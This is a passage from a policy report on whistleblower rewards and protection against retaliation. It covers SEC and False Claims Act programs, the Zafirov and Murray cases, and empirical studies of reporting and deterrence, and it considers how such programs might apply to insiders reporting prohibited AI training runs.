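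The decline continued in fiscal 2026. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 348 actions and about $1.1 billion in monetary relief. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that actions against public companies fell by 71 percent. The agency's leaders say they do not measure success by case counts or dollars. They have moved staff toward fraud cases, which take longer, and away from record-keeping violations. The previous leadership had brought 95 actions over record-keeping violations since fiscal 2022 and collected $2.3 billion in penalties. If this shift fully explains the decline, the numbers should recover as the fraud cases mature, but it is too early to tell.

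Rewards have been less steady. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC refused all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025, after a year in which total awards were the lowest since 2017. Even so, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that awards for fiscal 2026 as a whole were more than double those of 2025. If that figure refers to dollars, exactly double the 2025 total would be about $120 million, less than half of the 2024 figure.

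Because rewards trail enforcement by years, today's rewards mostly come from cases that earlier commissioners brought, and the recent fall in sanctions has probably not yet reduced them. Even if informants had been behind every case in fiscal 2026 and the SEC collected all $1.1 billion in sanctions, they could receive at most $330 million. An SEC informant therefore relies on the priorities of officials who may have left office by the time her case is ready. A False Claims Act informant depends less on officials' priorities because she can sue without the government's help, as long as the government doesn't move to dismiss her case.

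### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

That power to sue in the government's name may not survive. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, brought a qui tam suit against her employer, Florida Medical Associates, and related companies. She alleged that they had submitted false diagnosis codes to collect too much from Medicare, the federal health insurance program. Five years later the defendants asked the court to end the case on three constitutional grounds:

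- Under the Appointments Clause, the president must appoint officers of the United States, and nobody had appointed Zafirov.
- Under the Take Care Clause, the president must see that the laws are faithfully executed, and he has too little control over private informants to do so.
- Under the Vesting Clause, executive power belongs to the president alone, and suing on the government's behalf is an exercise of that power.

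Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle accepted the first argument in 2024 and dismissed the case without ruling on the other two. She found that a qui tam informant meets the Supreme Court's test for an officer, which requires holding a continuing position established by law and exercising significant federal authority.

On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, overturned her decision. Branch (2026), writing for the court in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, held that an informant has no continuing position, because the role lasts for one case, brings at most a single payment out of what the informant wins, and cannot pass to another informant if the first abandons the suit. Branch compared the informant to a customs appraiser picked to value one shipment, whom the Supreme Court had long ago held not to be an officer. An independent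 counsel who investigates senior officials, by contrast, is an officer, because a successor continues the work and the government pays for it. Because the lack of a continuing position settled the matter, the court did not decide whether informants exercise significant authority.

The Eleventh Circuit's Appointments Clause ruling in *Zafirov* agrees with those of four other appeals courts, but the court sent the other two arguments back to the district court. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the defendants had until 16 October to seek a rehearing and until 30 November to petition the Supreme Court. The firm expected qui tam enforcement to continue as before in the meantime. Similar challenges are pending elsewhere. The Third Circuit heard Janssen's appeal in March 2026 and then appointed a mediator, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). Dinsmore's *In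 Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that a Texas health-care company has raised the same objections in the Fifth Circuit.

Some judges want to reopen the question. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2023 that there are substantial arguments against qui tam suits, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed. Two Fifth Circuit judges have since criticized the device in separate opinions. Morrison Foerster expects the Supreme Court to take up the issue. The government's side has a decent answer to at least the Take Care argument. In Jackson's case, the government ended a suit it had earlier declined to join, and it is hard to claim that the president lacks control over litigation his lawyers can stop.

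The SEC's program does not face this problem, because its informants never sue on the government's behalf. Until the Supreme Court rules, a legislature that wanted to reward tips about prohibited AI training would take less legal risk by copying the SEC's program.

### Platt's criticism of the SEC program

SEC informants don't bring cases, but their lawyers may strongly influence which cases the agency brings. In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, argues that the SEC receives far more tips than its staff can examine. He says it has come to rely on private lawyers to sort them, in effect handing part of public enforcement to a small group of those lawyers. The same lawyers appear repeatedly behind successful claims, and some used to work at the SEC. The public sees little of their work because the confidentiality that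 protects informants also hides their lawyers.

Lawyers' incentives partly support this criticism. A whistleblower's lawyer usually works for a share of the reward. If that share is a third and the reward is 30 percent of the sanction, a $100 million sanction earns the lawyer $10 million and a $2 million sanction earns $200,000, perhaps for similar work. A lawyer who can choose will take the larger case. A whistleblower with evidence of a dangerous but lightly fined violation may not find a lawyer, and without one she cannot file anonymously.

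One reply is that SEC staff need some way to find the serious tips when two people can send 12,000 in a year. A lawyer who earns nothing from a failed tip has good reason to turn away hopeless clients and organize the evidence of the rest. The concentration of rewards also has an innocent explanation, which is that experienced firms attract strong cases and can reject weak ones. The lawyers have no formal power either, since SEC staff choose what to investigate, the commissioners authorize the cases, and anyone willing to give their name can file without a lawyer.

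The last reply is the weakest, because formal control over a tip means little if nobody reads it. The innocent explanation may well be right, but outsiders can't check it while the SEC keeps the names of successful claimants' lawyers secret. The agency could publish how often each law firm's tips lead to a case without identifying any client. The same concentration might be worse in an AI program, at least at first, because few whistleblower lawyers can tell from a training log whether a training run broke the law.

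### A broken law and money to collect

Both programs pay only for reports of violations of existing law. An SEC informant must report a violation of the federal securities laws, and a False Claims Act informant must show that someone knowingly cheated the government of money. An engineer who reported a very large training run today would not qualify under either program, however dangerous the model. If Congress capped the size of training runs, reporting a breach would earn a reward only if the company had also deceived its investors or the government, or if Congress wrote a reward into the new law.

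Because both programs pay informants a share of the money collected, a useful informant can also go unpaid. In September 2025 the SEC granted a reward to an informant who had explained complicated transactions to its staff, identified key witnesses and documents, and saved them a great deal of time. The informant received nothing, because the SEC had collected nothing from the violator. Rewards come out of a fund that holds sanctions from many cases and contained $318.5 million at the end of that month, but the statute ties each reward to what the SEC collects in the informant's own case and any related ones.

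## Evidence on what rewards do to reporting and to wrongdoing

The SEC and the Justice Department count the tips and suits they receive and the money they collect, but these totals cannot show whether rewards work. Tips may rise because insiders are more willing to report or because there is more fraud to report, and they may fall if rewards deter companies from breaking the law. Researchers have therefore looked for groups of insiders who faced different rewards in otherwise similar circumstances.

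Studies of whistleblower rewards measure how many people report, how good the reports are, and how much wrongdoing takes place. A program can draw many good reports and still fail to reduce wrongdoing, for example if nobody acts on them. The amount of wrongdoing is what ultimately matters for a limit on AI development, but it is also the hardest outcome to observe, because undetected violations don't appear in the data.

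### More reports

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who first exposes fraud at large American companies. They started with shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 against companies with at least $750 million in assets. They dropped weak cases, such as those that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then read around 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud, and this was often not the person the press had called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for it. Someone other than the company's leadership exposed the fraud in 152 cases. Employees did so in 17 percent of these, more than any other group, and the SEC did so in 7 percent.

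Health care offers a test of rewards, because the government pays so many medical bills that an employee who discovers fraud there can often bring a qui tam suit. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health-care frauds and 14 percent of the frauds in other industries. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but the finding depends on only four or five cases. The percentages correspond to about 7 of 17 health-care frauds and 19 of 135 elsewhere, and at the rate for other industries employees would have exposed two or three of the 17.

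Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, and Dyck and colleagues tested some rival explanations. A smaller share of lawsuits ended in dismissal or a small settlement in health care than in other industries, which is evidence against the idea that money attracted baseless accusations. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to expose fraud, so a habit of following rules does not explain the gap. Employees speak up less often in companies with many layers of management, but the health-care effect was about as large after allowing for this. A doctor's or nurse's sense of duty to patients could still account for some of the effect.

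A deeper problem is that the sample contains only frauds that came to light. Employees' share of these can rise because they expose frauds that would have stayed hidden, or because they report frauds that a journalist or regulator would have found a little later. The data cannot separate the two effects. Learning of a training run even a few weeks earlier could be valuable, but less so than discovering one that nobody else would have found.

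*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of money. A federal appeals court binds only the district courts in its own circuit, so a whistleblower can expect more money under the same law in some circuits than in others. Three appeals-court rulings, issued at different times, made False Claims Act suits more valuable in particular circuits by strengthening the whistleblower's bargaining position in settlement talks or by raising the available damages or penalties. The paper compares how more than 5,000 suits filed between 1994 and 2012 changed in the affected districts with how they changed elsewhere over the same period. Because the courts assign judges to cases at random, the rulings are unlikely to have followed local trends in fraud.

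Whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more suits, a modest increase, where rulings had raised an existing reward. This design cannot measure the effect of creating a reward where none exists, which could be much larger or otherwise different.

### Better reports

Dey and colleagues' results suggest that more money did not attract worse cases. In the affected districts, the Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit, the share of suits it joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3 percent. If the additional suits had been worse, the department should have dismissed them quickly and joined a smaller share of the total. Dey and colleagues read the longer investigations as a sign that the information was worth more, but they could also mean that the cases were more complicated. The increases in joined and settled suits are therefore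 better evidence, although they are small.

In a 2019 version of the paper, Dey and colleagues report that only 30 percent of suits end in a settlement, and they acknowledge that this raises the concern that rewards trigger many meritless claims. Although most suits fail, the additional ones that larger rewards bring in seem to be no worse than the rest. A legislature choosing between a 20 percent and a 30 percent reward should care mainly about those additional suits, while an agency deciding how many investigators to hire has to plan for all of them.

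### Less wrongdoing

Deterrence is hard to study because nobody knows how much accounting fraud goes undetected. Dodd-Frank's rewards also applied to nearly every listed American company at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) partly gets around this second problem by comparing companies where the prospect of a reward was new with companies where insiders could already earn one under state law. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had passed False Claims Acts broad enough to cover financial fraud. If one of those states' pension funds owned shares in a company, accounting fraud there could count as fraud against the state, and insiders could earn a reward for reporting it.

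Berger and Lee compared changes in the two groups' F-scores, which estimate from a company's published accounts how likely it is to have manipulated them. When the SEC's program began, the score fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. The earlier state laws had reduced it by 11.5 percent, and by more where they offered whistleblowers more money. Berger and Lee cite an estimate that about 11 percent of large listed companies commit fraud in an average year. At that rate, a 17 percent reduction, the middle of their range, would prevent fraud at roughly 2 percent of these companies.

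Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* describes Berger and Lee's study as the first to link a whistleblower law to the probability of deterring corporate fraud. The study's main weakness is its use of the F-score, which measures suspicious accounts rather than fraud. A manager who learned to cheat less visibly would improve the score without becoming more honest. Dodd-Frank also introduced rewards and protection from retaliation together, so the fall in scores after 2011 cannot be attributed to the rewards alone, though the stronger effect of more generous state laws suggests that money played a part. Berger and Lee did not try to estimate the program's costs.

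A separate study by Wiedman and Zhu used accruals, the entries a company books before any cash changes hands. It also concluded that the SEC's program deterred aggressive reporting, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). The agreement between the two measures is reassuring, but both come from accounts the companies prepared themselves.

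Medicare has better records because it stores every claim for payment. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023; published in an economics journal in 2025) used claims from 1999 to 2016 to estimate how spending on a practice changed after whistleblowers sued over it. He studied the four largest groups of successful suits that he could match to the data, and estimated what Medicare would have spent without them. For three groups, he based the estimate on a combination of other kinds of care whose costs had grown similarly, sometimes years earlier or later. For the fourth, he used hospitals in states where nobody had been sued.

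| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated claims for unusually expensive patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | –$42 million |
| Needless hospital stays for a spinal procedure | $214 million | $281 million |
| Other needless hospital admissions | $172 million | about $1.2 billion |

The total saving is $18.9 billion, about ten times the settlements, but 92 percent of it comes from the first row. The other three cases saved around $1.5 billion against settlements of about $1 billion, a respectable but much smaller return. The saving in the first row also depends on the assumption that the inflated claims would have kept growing. If spending in every case had stayed level without the suits, the total would be $5.56 billion, still nearly three times the settlements. According to Leder-Luis, the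 payment formula that hospitals exploited was the one in force before 2004, so a change in the rules may explain part of the fall in spending.

The Botox case shows how a settlement can fail to reduce the conduct it punishes. About two months after the manufacturer settled over promoting the drug for headaches, regulators approved it for migraines, and spending went up.

These suits are large, successful ones that account for about 7 percent of the money from health-care whistleblower settlements, so they are weak evidence about the typical suit. Leder-Luis also points out that he measured the benefit of particular cases within the existing system and did not compare that system with one without rewards. Government auditors might eventually have caught some of the same frauds, though they would probably have cost more. By his estimate, federal agencies and courts spent at most $108.5 million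 on health-care whistleblower suits in 2018, while Medicare's main audit program cost $809 million.

### Experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can see every violation, including unreported ones, and can change the reward while holding everything else constant. However, the stakes are tiny and nobody's career is at risk.

Schmolke and Utikal (2016) ran a game in which one participant could enrich himself at other people's expense and an onlooker could report him to an authority with the power to punish. Rewards, fines for staying silent, and even a plain instruction to report all made reports more likely, and fines had the strongest effect. This weakens the case for rewards over fines, but a fine for silence works only if the authority can later prove who knew, which it may be unable to do when the project is secret.

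Butler and colleagues ran an experiment that more closely resembled a company breaking the law. They recruited 471 people at a Californian university and assigned most of them to firms of one manager and two employees. Team exercises at the start built some loyalty within each firm. The manager could then break the law, which doubled a fund shared by the firm's members but took money from six other participants who played the public. Each employee decided in advance whether to report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50, and in half of the conditions it also earned a $5 reward.

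Across sessions, Butler and colleagues also varied whether the public knew that the manager's crime cost them money, and whether the public could send a whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The table gives the share of employees who were willing to report.

| Public knew of its loss | Public could judge the whistleblower | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
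| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

A net gain of $2.50 at least tripled the share of employees willing to report in three of the four settings and made no difference in the fourth. The experiment provides almost no evidence about deterrence, because only about 8 percent of the 103 managers broke the law. They did so less often when rewards were offered, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

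Butler and colleagues summarize several other experiments that tested deterrence directly. In one on price-fixing cartels, paying the first member who reported led to many reports and strongly discouraged cartels from forming. An earlier cartel experiment also produced more reports but no fall in prices, so customers were no better off. In a bribery experiment, rewards and amnesty strongly deterred people who dealt with each other only once but had a limited effect on those who did so repeatedly. Members of an AI research team work together for years, so they more closely resemble the second group, which was harder to deter.

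### Whether money drives out conscience

Psychologists have a name for the risk, raised earlier, that an offer of money weakens the moral motive to report: crowding out.

Butler and colleagues expected rewards to work less well when the public could pass judgment on whistleblowers, because people might think less of someone who took money. They found the opposite. Among employees whose public knew of its loss, rewards raised reporting by 39 percentage points when the public could express its judgment by sending faces, and had no effect when it could not. To explain the lack of effect, they suggest that some employees were already willing to report out of sympathy with the victims, and that payment undermined this motive when the public could not judge them. They call this speculation because they did not design the experiment to test it.

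Some other experiments have found that rewards can reduce reporting. In *The incentives matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel used experimental surveys of a representative sample to compare rewards, fines, duties and legal protection, and concluded that offering money sometimes leads to less reporting. However, their respondents were describing what they would do, and people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they would inform for cash. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which incentive programs sometimes led to less reporting than offering nothing.

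The most troubling evidence comes from *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, a field experiment in which employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education could confidentially report colleagues who failed to turn up for work. The researcher randomly varied whether a report earned money and whether employees believed it would have consequences. Among those who heard examples of the penalties absent colleagues might face, 15 percent made a report when offered no money. Offering money to this group reduced reporting, apparently because people disliked being paid to harm their peers. An engineer who reports her own team is in much the same position, but a supplier who reports a customer isn't harming a peer and may find it easier to take the money.

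Against this, Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review of the experimental literature by Wallmeier, which found that rewards make people more likely to report, although the evidence on crowding out itself is conflicting. The study of health-care fraud also suggests that rewards don't deter reporting, because employees there exposed more fraud even though the available reward could have weakened their other motives. The appeals-court study is weaker evidence, because its whistleblowers could already earn large rewards before the rulings, so any harm from introducing rewards had already happened.

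Experimenters cannot pay participants millions of dollars, so their experiments do not show whether a reward as large as the SEC's would overcome people's distaste for being rewarded. Field evidence from fraud cases suggests that it usually does. A small reward for reporting a colleague's minor breach seems much more likely to do harm, which is a reason not to offer rewards for reporting breaches of the mildest limits on AI development.

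Rewards can also go to someone other than the whistleblower. Kelly, Lennard and Tian tested prosocial rewards, which bring the whistleblower no personal gain. These raised the likelihood of reporting and motivated people no less than cash. The study found weak evidence that they worked by making reporting seem more moral. The research concerns programs inside organizations, where a whistleblower may have less to lose. Someone who expects to forfeit several years' salary would still need compensation.

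### Whether rewards draw reports away from employers

The Institute for Legal Reform, arguing on behalf of business in *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), raises a different objection, that qui tam rewards let employees ignore their employer's reporting system and go straight to court. It proposes capping the reward at 10 percent for anyone who sues without first reporting internally, and at $15 million in every case.

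The 2019 version of Dey and colleagues' study gives this complaint some support, since whistleblowers had reported internally first in only half of the suits. But that does not show that rewards caused the low rate, and the 2021 study tests this more directly. If larger rewards led people to skip internal reporting, the additional suits should have come mostly from people who had not told their employer, and the share of suits with an earlier internal report should have dropped. Dey and colleagues found no such drop. Their data leave out complaints that companies resolved without a lawsuit, so the study cannot show whether rewards reduced the number of these complaints.

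Insiders who skip the internal step often seem to have good reasons. According to the 2019 version, they are less likely to report internally at poorly governed companies, which are less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. In the suits Dey and colleagues read for the 2021 study, employees usually said that their employer had ignored the problem. They described attempts to cover it up in 10 percent of cases and an internal investigation in 6 percent. These are only the employees' accounts, and employees whose company fixed the problem had no reason to sue, so companies in general probably behave better. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone within the organization, but at least 83 percent made their last report to an outsider.

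A reporting system that leads to no real punishment may be worse than having no system. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes an experiment in which almost nobody used an internal channel when the penalties for misconduct were mild and hesitant, and misconduct was more common with the channel than without it. The researchers suspect that having a formal system weakened people's own motivation to behave well. So a law that made insiders report to their employer first would rely on a channel that works only in companies willing to punish their own staff.

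### What famous cases reveal about motives

Experiments show how people respond to small sums, but they can't show what someone about to expose a large employer is thinking. To investigate this, Beri and Baker's March 2026 study drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. For each case, they spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews and news reports, and recorded 58 items of information about the person, the organization and the course of events.

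At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers discussed earlier had partly moral motives and 27 percent had partly financial ones. Five were motivated by rewards from outside and five by benefits from an employer, such as the pay that an internal auditor might expect for finding a problem. These counts include two people who had both. Money might have been the sole motive in only one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme and did not work for him.

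Whistleblowers have an interest in presenting themselves as principled, and journalists like stories with heroes. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and considering the incentives of colleagues who had stayed silent. They left an item blank when they were unsure. These precautions are sensible, but assessing motives still requires judgment, and two people coding the same press reports could easily disagree.

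The sample's other limits are harder to fix. The sample has only thirty cases, nearly three-quarters of them American, and all are famous successes. Beri and Baker say they would have liked to include failed reports and cases in which nobody reported.

Because of that last gap, the study can't show what rewards would have added. Suppose that 100 insiders know of serious wrongdoing and no reward is available. Ten report out of conscience despite the risk, and a researcher who studies them will find that all ten acted on principle. A $5 million reward might have led another 30 to report, or none, but the researcher can't tell which from studying the ten, because the people whose decisions a reward might change are the ones who stayed silent. Beri and Baker therefore warn against treating the low figure for money as evidence that rewards don't matter.

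*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* covers 26 people involved in qui tam suits, in which whistleblowers can receive a share of the money recovered. Their three main motives, as Beri and Baker report, were integrity, justice and altruism. Their shares ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, according to Bankhead (2010). Most felt the money had not been worth the personal toll, though 22 of the 26 still thought they had done something important. So at least some people still act on conscience when money is available. But this sample too includes only people who came forward, not the colleagues who decided against it.

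### From fraud to AI training

People inside an organization learn things that outsiders would struggle to discover, and money persuades some of them to report. This is the finding that applies best to AI development, while the sizes of the effects apply much less well.

Fraud usually leaves a victim with a reason to complain and a record of the loss, such as Medicare's claims database or a fall in a company's stock price. A prohibited training run may harm nobody for months or years, and no one files a claim. In the study of corporate fraud, journalists, analysts, regulators and short sellers exposed cases as well as employees. Most of these outsiders would have little evidence of a hidden training run, so an insider's report should be worth more, but an authority would also have less evidence to check it against. Secret training also has no equivalent of the F-score, so a government might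 run a bounty program for years without learning whether it had deterred anyone.

In an experiment by Butler and colleagues, students played for a few dollars. When the public did not know what the crime cost them, rewards raised reporting by about 36 percentage points, and the prospect of public judgment lowered it by about 15. Most people are similarly unaware of the risk from an unreleased AI model. If AI insiders would respond as the students did, the results favor paying informants and keeping their names secret.

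Equity is a more serious obstacle. Schmolke and Utikal found that insiders were more likely to report misconduct that harmed them, and an engineer who owns shares in a company stands to gain from its violations. Employees in Butler and colleagues' experiment also gained from their manager's crime, and about a third were still willing to report it. But they kept their gains afterwards, whereas a ruinous sanction would make the engineer's shares worthless.

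Some AI researchers have millions of dollars at stake, and the field data include nobody quite like them. When Dyck and colleagues checked whether stock options affected their results, the companies in the top quarter had option holdings averaging at least $6,699 per employee. Beri and Baker repeat a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

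Salaries differ almost as much. Dey and colleagues estimate that a False Claims Act whistleblower can expect a reward of about $140,000 and loses up to $6,500 a year in income, so the reward covers more than 20 years of losses. They inferred incomes from the neighborhoods where people lived, so they could easily have missed pay cuts that did not force people to move. Even if the estimate is right, it describes people for whom $140,000 is a lot of money. A reward of that size would do little to persuade the engineer in the earlier example, who had $4 million to lose.

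A law that reduced accounting fraud by 17 percent would be a success. But if a law reduced prohibited AI training by the same proportion, about five out of six illegal runs would still go ahead, and a single one could be a disaster.

Timing makes the comparison worse. Most of the savings that Leder-Luis measured came from frauds that would have continued for years, so even a late suit was worth bringing. A training run can be over in a few months, and insiders may delay reporting in the hope of a larger reward, as described earlier. Scheetz and Wall found that telling office workers and managers about Dodd-Frank's rewards appeared to make them more inclined to delay a report. Follow-up interviews suggested that one cause was confusion over whether the award depended on the size of the fraud or of the sanction.

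## How protection against retaliation works and how often it succeeds

An employer can fire an informant within weeks, while a reward may take years to arrive. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the Swiss bank UBS, told his supervisor in December 2011 and again in January 2012 that two traders were breaking SEC rules. UBS fired him about a month after the second report. He sued, and a jury awarded him $903,300. The Supreme Court ruled for him on a disputed point of law in 2024, but by the end of 2025 he had lost the award. His case depended on what a whistleblower must prove and what the employer must prove in reply.

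### The steps of a claim

Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. A whistleblower must first have made a protected disclosure. Under this law, an employee of a publicly traded company must have reported what she reasonably believed, even if mistakenly, to be certain kinds of fraud or a breach of SEC rules. She must have reported it to a federal agency, Congress or someone with authority over her at work. Murray's complaint concerned an SEC rule because he had to certify that his research on mortgage securities was independent, and the traders wanted it to support their business strategies. An engineer who warned her manager about a dangerous model would probably fail at this step unless the company had also deceived its shareholders. If the company's shares were not publicly traded, the law might not cover her at all.

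The employer must also have known about the disclosure. UBS could hardly deny this, because the supervisor Murray spoke to was the one who recommended removing him. An insider who sends an authority an anonymous tip will find knowledge harder to prove. If her manager guesses that she sent it and fires her for "poor performance", she has to show that he suspected her. Beri and Baker suggest that some whistleblowers go public partly because retaliation against a known whistleblower is easier to recognize.

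Sarbanes-Oxley forbids an employer to punish a whistleblower by firing, demoting, suspending, threatening or harassing her, or by treating her worse at work in any other way. She has to show that her disclosure contributed to the punishment, and the employer can answer that it would have done the same without the disclosure. If she wins, she is entitled to her job back, her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including the cost of the lawsuit.

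She has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which she must do before going to court. The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation under this and 24 other federal laws. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* describes the process. Investigators check that the complaint meets the legal requirements, ask the employer for its account and let the employee rebut it. They may then interview witnesses, review documents and try to mediate. If the department has not issued a final decision after 180 days, she can take the case to federal court.

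### What "contributing factor" means

Employers seldom write down that they are firing someone for reporting, so the cause is often the hardest part to prove. Murray's supervisor recommended removing him soon after giving him a strong performance review, which looks suspicious. UBS argued that Murray also had to prove that UBS was hostile toward him for reporting. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, agreed in 2022 and threw out the verdict in his favor.

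The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. According to Justia's summary of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), a whistleblower must prove that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, but need not prove ill will. Moving an employee out only because her report made the traders unwilling to work with her is still punishment for reporting, even if her manager likes her.

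The two sides also face different standards of proof. The whistleblower has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Suppose a company lays off its ten lowest-rated engineers, including a whistleblower whose manager lowered her rating after she reported a violation. If jurors think there is a 60 percent chance she would have been laid off anyway, the company loses, though it would have won under a more-likely-than-not standard.

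UBS also objected to the trial judge's instruction that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. The Supreme Court left that objection open. The jurors evidently found the instruction difficult, and sent the judge a note asking, among other things, whether a colleague could contribute inactively, by thinking "I'm not fighting for him".

In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three judges held that the jury instruction was too broad. The words "tended to" let jurors consider whether whistleblowing generally gets people fired, rather than whether it got Murray fired. "Affect in any way" also covered effects that did not contribute to the firing. For example, if a company consults its lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower, her report has affected the dismissal without necessarily causing it. The court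 sent the case back, and according to Insurance Journal (2025), UBS no longer had to pay the award or $1.77 million for Murray's legal bills. Those bills were nearly twice the award, so few people could afford to sue if losing employers did not have to cover them.

Murray's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again and said that eight appeals courts had adopted the broader definition of "contributing factor" that the Second Circuit rejected. The Court refused on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The definition therefore still depends on where the employee sues. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has used the broader wording.

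The two definitions would probably lead to different verdicts in only a few cases, because a jury that thinks a report affected a firing will usually also think the report helped cause it. The delay did Murray more harm than the difference in definitions. Almost 14 years after UBS fired him, he was no longer entitled to any of the money the jury had awarded.

### Why Dodd-Frank protects only people who have told the SEC

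Dodd-Frank, the law that created the SEC's rewards, also has its own ban on retaliation, which is more generous than the one in Sarbanes-Oxley.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the employee must have told | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | The SEC |
| First step after retaliation | Complaint to the Labor Department | Lawsuit in federal court |
| Usual deadline | 180 days | Six years |
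| Lost pay | Actual amount, with interest | Double, with interest |

Paul Somers told senior managers at Digital Realty, a real-estate company, that he suspected violations of securities law. The company fired him soon afterwards, before he had reported anything to the SEC. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. The statute defines a whistleblower as a person who gives information "to the Commission", and that definition applies to its ban on retaliation. The justices also thought the restriction made sense, because Congress wanted people to report to the SEC and could reserve both the financial rewards and the stronger protection for those who did. The SEC's rules had extended protection to people who reported only to their employer, but the Court gave those rules no weight because the statute was clear.

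Once an employee has reported to the SEC, Dodd-Frank also protects her from retaliation for reporting internally, so the order of the two reports matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) notes that about 80 percent of the people who received SEC rewards in 2016 had first reported inside their company. Under the *Digital Realty* ruling, Dodd-Frank would not have protected any of them between the two reports.

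The reward rules are more lenient, giving people who report internally first 120 days to go to the SEC. An engineer who was fired days after telling her manager could still claim a reward by contacting the SEC the following week, but she could not claim double back pay for the dismissal. A careful lawyer would therefore tell her to contact the SEC before her manager. If an AI law copied Dodd-Frank's definition, insiders would get the same advice, even when telling the chief executive might have stopped a prohibited run that day.

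The Supreme Court also quotes a criminal statute that could matter more for AI. Under it, anyone who intentionally retaliates against a person for truthfully telling a law enforcement officer about any federal offense can be sentenced to up to ten years in prison. If Congress made prohibited training a crime, truthful reports to federal investigators would therefore already have some protection. But a prosecutor would have to bring the case, and a conviction would not by itself give the whistleblower her job back.

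### How often complaints succeed

OSHA publishes the outcomes of the complaints it handles. In the six fiscal years from 2018 to 2023 it recorded 803 outcomes under Sarbanes-Oxley.

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 | 1% |
| Settlement | 156 | 19% |
| Dismissal | 466 | 58% |
| Employee moved the case to federal court | 89 | 11% |
| Employee withdrew the complaint | 83 | 10% |

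About one in five Sarbanes-Oxley complaints brought the employee something, almost always through a settlement. OSHA decided 475 cases itself and found for the employee in nine of them, or about 2 percent. In the law's first three years, 3.6 percent of whistleblowers won before OSHA and 6.5 percent won on appeal. Results were similar across all the anti-retaliation laws that OSHA enforced from 2018 to 2023. It found for the employee in 1 percent of those cases, and 24 percent ended in a settlement.

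These figures probably understate the chances of someone with a strong case. Anyone who loses a job can file a complaint, and some who do were fired for good reasons. Employers also have the most reason to settle cases they expect to lose, which leaves weaker ones for OSHA to decide. Some of the 89 employees who went to court may have won there. But a settlement counts as a good outcome in these figures however small it was, and people who never complained are left out, including those who missed the 180-day deadline.

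OSHA's whistleblower staff also fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers. The firm reports that new cases rose from 3,243 to 3,352 over the same period, so cases per employee went from about 22 to 29. The Labor Department's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would move 38 of the 114 employees to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would take over every retaliation law, including Sarbanes-Oxley, except the one on workplace safety. The new office's share of the staff would roughly match its share of the cases, but it would have other duties as well, and the department has not explained how the office would run the investigations.

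### How often employers retaliate

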